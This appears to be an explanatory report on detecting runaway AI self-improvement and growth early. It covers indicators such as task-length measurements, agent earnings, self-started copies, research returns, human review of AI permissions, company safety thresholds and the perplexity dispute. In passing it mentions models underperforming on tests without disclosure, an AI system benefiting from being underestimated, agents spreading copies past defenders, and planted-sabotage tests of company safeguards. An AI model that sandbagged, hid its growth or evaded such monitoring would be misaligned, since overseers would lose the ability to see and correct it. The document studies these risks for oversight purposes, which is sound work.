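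Fear of falling behind has the opposite effect, making players more likely to start. Suppose r is 3/2, damage adds up, and a player who waits while the other starts also loses p from being overtaken. If the other starts, starting gives −2 and waiting gives −3/2 − p, so a player who expects the other to start will also start if p is above ½. Without that fear, both players would wait, whatever they expected the other to do. Claims that the leader will gain a decisive advantage raise p, whether or not they are true.

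Governments also have options that the game leaves out. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a country that expects a rival to use powerful AI to destroy its sovereignty. The country might try to stop the rival by force, even at the risk of nuclear war. A race that both sides entered for safety could then lead to war before either side had powerful AI.

An agreement to wait also requires a clear idea of what counts as starting. AI already helps to build better AI, so no single decision separates today's research from the process that Conitzer's players are deciding whether to start. He suggests that people could create such a decision by defining a red line, but that may be difficult. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, he joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. The suggestions ranged from better cybersecurity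 to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thought they varied this much because the participants had different outcomes in mind.

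## Measurements that would show the growth early

A red line for AI development has to refer to something people can measure, preferably before AI systems have gained much influence. A good indicator shows whether getting better at tasks brings a system more money, copies, improvements or access, not only how capable the system is. It should also change before influence does, and it should be hard to game, because companies may want to hide growth from regulators or exaggerate it to investors, and an AI system may benefit if people underestimate it.

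Test scores alone can mislead us about which AI agents are close to paying for themselves. If an agent's score on an accounting test rises from 60% to 90% but clients still refuse to hire it, it earns no more than before. Another agent's score might stay at 60% while its running costs halve, which could be enough for it to start covering them from its earnings.

### Test scores and task lengths

Test scores move early because a company can test a model before giving it any access. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats scores on research tasks as a leading indicator of how much AI research could be automated. But real research has vaguer goals, takes longer and involves more coordination than the tests do, so rising scores show that automation is getting closer but not how far away it is.

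Test scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Answers may leak into a model's training data and raise its score. Models have also sometimes performed below their ability without disclosing it. Tests also stop measuring improvement once a model reaches the top score, as Claude Opus 4.6 had on all of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests by February 2026.

METR designed its task-length measurements to last longer. It gives a model tasks that take skilled people from seconds to many hours, then fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The headline figure is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter length. In early 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues put the best model's length at an 80% success rate at 1 hour 10 minutes.

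The length of the tasks AI can complete doubled about every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024, according to Chan and colleagues' September paper on intelligence explosions. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI could do research tasks that take a person several months. Tadepalli's estimate is slower, at 131 days per doubling. At that rate task length would grow sevenfold in a year, compared with 16-fold if it doubled every three months, so the trend is uncertain.

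The individual readings are even less certain. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours to 66, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the recent pace. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". To find where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones METR had. More capable models are even harder to measure unless METR adds longer tasks, which are expensive because someone has to measure how long they take a person.

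Even a precise estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete would measure only capability, not the resources and access that interact with it. The estimate helps show which research jobs AI could take over, but a model that can do a week's work in a test may have no budget, no permissions and no way to start a copy of itself.

### Indicators for each coupling

Most of the warning levels below are break-even points in the models of Qu, Crawley, Cunningham, Mohseni and their colleagues. Crossing one would mean that a process could keep growing by itself if conditions stayed the same, not that disaster was close.

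| Coupling | What to measure | Warning level | Who has the data | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' work brings in money | Earnings divided by all costs, including human help | Above 1 for months at a time | Operators, payment firms, cloud companies | About 0.67 for Claude Fable 5 on freelance projects, if it spends its full allowance |
| Revenue buys better AI | Combined strength of the software, training and research loops | Above 1 | AI companies | No full estimate; revenue growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 |
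| Agents start copies | Working instances started, divided by instances shut down | Above 1 | Cloud companies, security teams | No regular public count |
| Copies cooperate | Success rate at several team sizes | High enough to replace losses, such as 20% | Developers, government testers | Gain from cooperation (s) of 0.025 to 0.328, in groups of up to 16 |
| AI improves AI | Returns to research effort | Above 1 | AI companies | Central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, or 0.96 with a different measure of effort |
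| AI improves AI | Generation time | Each cycle shorter than the last by a steady percentage | AI companies | Three months or more for a major training run |
| Institutions grant access | Spending and irreversible actions without human approval | Rising while review would still catch costly mistakes | The institutions, their banks and insurers | No common count |
| AI systems need people less | Share of output that would survive without people | 75% in Mohseni's example | Chipmakers, power companies, statistical agencies | No direct measure; the nearest substitute was flat in July 2026 |

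**Money.** The first reading may already be out of date, since halving costs, as Fable 5.1 did on coding tasks, would double the ratio to 1.33. An operator could make an agent look self-sufficient by leaving out costs such as human help. Payment firms and cloud companies can check the figures, since they see what an agent receives and what it spends on servers.

For AI companies, revenue is the easiest part of the loop to observe. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then reached an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from a change in which company is largest. OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. If two companies with equal revenue grew at steady rates of 3.5-fold and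 10-fold, their total would grow 6.8-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, although neither had sped up. Revenue is therefore a better indicator when it is tracked separately for each company, along with how much of it goes into compute and research.

**Copies.** Counting the instances started and shut down tends to underestimate growth, because defenders know about every instance they remove but not about every new one. Suppose they see 200 new instances in a week and shut down 250. The ratio of new instances to shutdowns appears to be 0.8, which would mean the population is shrinking. But if they detect only 60% of new instances, about 333 were started, and the ratio is 1.33. Security teams can estimate the share they miss by planting harmless test programs and counting how many they find.

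**Cooperation.** Tests on small groups can miss a population threshold, but enough of them can help to predict one. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time alone, Crawley and Tanaka's formula gives a group of 16 such agents a success rate of 17% when s is 0.05 and 28% when s is 0.1. The corresponding thresholds are 31 agents and 6. A laboratory that ran 100 trials with 16 agents could barely tell these cases apart, because chance alone could move each result by 7 to 9 percentage points. It could tell them apart with 400 trials, but that would take 6,400 agent runs. No number of trials with 16 agents would reveal whether a different kind of cooperation appears among 1,000.

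**Self-improvement.** Outsiders cannot estimate the returns to research effort well because they do not know how companies divide their research spending. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues ask companies to report how much they spend on people, on compute for experiments and on compute for running AI researchers. The March paper proposes a simpler figure, the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. That percentage should rise as AI replaces researchers, but it also rises if chips become more expensive or the company wastes them.

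Another measurement is how much research productivity rises with each gain in capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it had risen about 9% per point on Epoch AI's index, compared with the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching that level. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year.

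Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do without approval, such as changing working code, starting a training run or releasing a model. The lists take little extra work, because companies that use agents already have to set the agents' permissions. But they record the rules, not what people do. If managers approve every request without reading it, human control can disappear while the list stays the same for years.

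A company could check this by planting known mistakes in the decisions that people approve. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes one year and 20 of 50 two years later, their ability to stop a bad decision has halved, regardless of what is on the list. The March paper proposes a harsher test, in which testers tell an AI system to sabotage experiments and measure how often the company's safeguards catch it. This would test whether the safeguards work, but not whether a model would attempt sabotage without being told to.

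**Dependence on people.** *Tracking the economic singularity*, from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, provides the closest regular measure of how much of the economy would survive without people. It estimates how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital (the owners of machines, buildings and software) and how much goes to labor, all the way down the supply chain. Suppose a device sells for $100. Its maker pays $35 to workers, keeps $25 for capital and pays $40 to a supplier, which pays half of that to its own workers and keeps the other half for capital. Capital's share is then $25 + $20, or 45%.

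At 100%, nobody in the supply chain would earn anything for their work, and machines could make more machines without human labor. The July 2026 reading for electronics was flat or slightly falling, as we would expect from the other couplings while people still run the chip factories.

Capital's share could still give a late or confusing warning. It could reach 90% while the remaining 10% paid people for repairs that machines couldn't do, so output would soon fall to zero without those workers. Automating the repairs might then raise the share by only 10 points but end production's need for human labor. A more direct test would be to record how long a data center, power station or chip factory can run with nobody inside, and what eventually stops it.

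Stanford's tracker has 12 indicators, which together show no decisive evidence of an economic transformation. Six, including growth in output and productivity, are neutral. Two provide strong evidence by the tracker's statistical test, but both continue upward trends that began well before current AI systems. These figures are hard to game, but they would probably move only after AI systems had gained a great deal of influence.

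### Who would see the readings

AI companies hold most of the data on self-improvement, and they use new models internally before anyone outside can test them. Chan and colleagues warned in September that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing. They found that existing reporting rules either do not properly cover internal use or do not specify what to report. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but that description need not include measurements of self-improvement.

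The September paper therefore proposes standard reports to governments and independent auditors on what limits AI progress, how much research AI does, how fast models improve, who decides to widen a model's internal use, and what has gone wrong. Governments could also require outside tests before a company uses a new model internally, or place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so the idea has some support inside the companies it would affect.

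The March paper describes 14 measures and suggests who should start with which. Companies could begin with permission lists, AI's role in major decisions and how researchers spend their time. Governments could collect the more sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry totals, while outsiders could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

Chan and colleagues admit that many of these measures lag behind events. Staff numbers, for example, may rise as AI makes each researcher more valuable, and fall only when AI can do nearly everything. Some measures could also barely move at the most important moment. If tasks cannot replace one another, increasing the automated share of research from 90% to 99% raises the limit on its speed from 10 times the original pace to 100 times.

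Companies might understate automation to avoid regulation, as the March paper notes, but they might also overstate it. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared shortly before the company planned to go public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and describes METR as having close ties to the industry. An outside assessor can reduce such doubts but not remove them when the company can redact the evidence. METR secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on anything Anthropic had redacted, and future agreements should include the same condition.

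### Thresholds in company frameworks

The leading companies publish safety frameworks that say which capabilities call for stronger precautions. In the versions that the March paper describes, all three of the largest American developers include AI research:

- **Anthropic** sets its threshold at squeezing two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- **OpenAI** has a "High" level for models as useful as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024.
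- **Google DeepMind** recommends strong security for models that could significantly speed up AI development.

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest of these to express as a number, but it is hard to apply in time. If progress suddenly became three times as fast, an average over the past 12 months would take six months to reach a factor of two. By then, the company would have made as much progress as it previously made in 18 months. Averaging over a shorter period would give an earlier but noisier warning.

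Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to distinguish a speedup of 1.97 times from one of 2, and this is already a problem. When Anthropic said in August that its speedup was still below twofold, one of its private figures implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation, as Brinsa reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that must act only when it is sure it has crossed a threshold will usually act late. Acting when the upper end of the estimate crosses the threshold would be safer, but would cause more false alarms.

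A threshold should also trigger a specified action. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what values of its published automation figures it would limit its research. Bodkin et al. propose that independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could explain how it worked, the company would have to stop developing it until someone could. After repeated failures, it would withdraw the affected releases.

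Such an audit would measure whether people could still take the work back, which the other indicators do not measure. It would also be fairly hard to game, since researchers cannot easily fake an understanding of a complicated system when questioned. But it might slow a company that used it while rivals did not. Researchers could also understand every part of a project and still be unable to predict what the resulting model would do.

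The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organization, started a project with an initial grant of $875,000 because there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, looks for thresholds in how a company sets up its systems. He asks what separates true self-improvement from routine development and which configurations need stronger safeguards. This fits the idea of measuring couplings, because the same model can be part of a closed loop in one company and a tool for programmers in another. A company can change a configuration in an afternoon, so regulators would have to check more than once.

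### Has the pace of discovery changed?

Public discoveries can be used to check AI's effects without relying on company reports. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR collected data on discoveries in software security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether the pace had changed around the start of the year. It changed most sharply for discoveries of security flaws.

| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026, by date | Annual pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
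|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 11 times | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI may have found more of the flaws than the last column suggests, since reports do not always credit it. But people also spent more on looking for flaws, so AI's ability is not the only possible cause.

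One security company counted 45% more reported flaws in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. This may be an example of capability rising faster than its effects, although attackers can start exploiting a flaw months after it becomes public.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, though the acceleration was hard to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on one large preprint site rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped settle three problems from well-known lists in 2026, which METR considers only weak evidence of acceleration.

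Algorithms matter most for self-improvement, and METR found no clear change in any of seven series on algorithms. One series tracks a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had contributed five of the improvements, a fairly small share of the total. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 rating points a year, and a language model was credited in only one change to its code, which made the program 0.6% faster.

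This is evidence against a rapid, general acceleration in algorithms, but secrecy weakens it. A company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it secret. Anthropic has also deliberately limited how much the public version of Fable 5 can help with building frontier models. The public series could therefore stay flat while progress inside companies sped up. A rise in the public series would still be strong evidence of acceleration.

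### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more general limit in November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

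Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually came next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four words each time. Better prediction lowers perplexity. Perplexity has two advantages over task length. Developers can calculate it during training, long before a model has any tools or customers, and they do not need new tasks whenever models improve.

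Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the limit could therefore keep improving its models in ways the limit did not cover.

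A company could game perplexity by adding a step that changes the model's probabilities. Suppose the model gives the correct word a probability of 0.8 each time, for a perplexity of 1.25. The added step lowers that probability to 0.4 and spreads the rest among many other words. Perplexity doubles to 2.5, but the correct word is still the model's first choice, so a program that always picks the first choice writes exactly the same text. An inspector could detect this particular trick by removing the added step, but only with direct access to the model.

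Kaplan's objections to using perplexity as the only limit are convincing. They are weaker against using it as an early sign that a model needs more expensive tests, especially if inspectors can calculate it themselves. Neither use would reveal a coupling between capability, resources and replication, because a model has the same perplexity whether its owner gives it no budget or a billion dollars, and whether one copy is running or a million.

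### Can anyone draw a useful red line?

Some researchers doubt that any measurement could serve as a red line. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, and Bodkin and colleagues report that 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Yet participants were skeptical about defining effective red lines for it, and one said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion that people fear.

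Twenty-five people are too few to show what the whole field thinks, and researchers' views may depend on where they work. Interviews described in the newsletter The Attack Surface found that lead researchers and chief executives at AI companies regularly discuss self-improvement, while academics discuss it less and are more skeptical. One explanation was that people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies. The people with the best access to the data may therefore also be the most inclined to see acceleration in it.

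The objection about concreteness is a good one if crossing a line must trigger something drastic. Suppose there is a 5% chance that runaway growth has begun. An indicator would cross its line 80% of the time if it had, and 10% of the time if it had not. After a crossing, the chance that growth has really begun is

0.04/(0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 30%.

That chance is too low to justify shutting down an industry, but easily high enough to justify an inspection or a short pause in widening a model's permissions. If a second, independent indicator of the same quality also crossed its threshold, the chance would rise to about 77%. Payment records and counts of running instances could be independent, but two figures from the same company's internal survey would not be, so the second would add much less.
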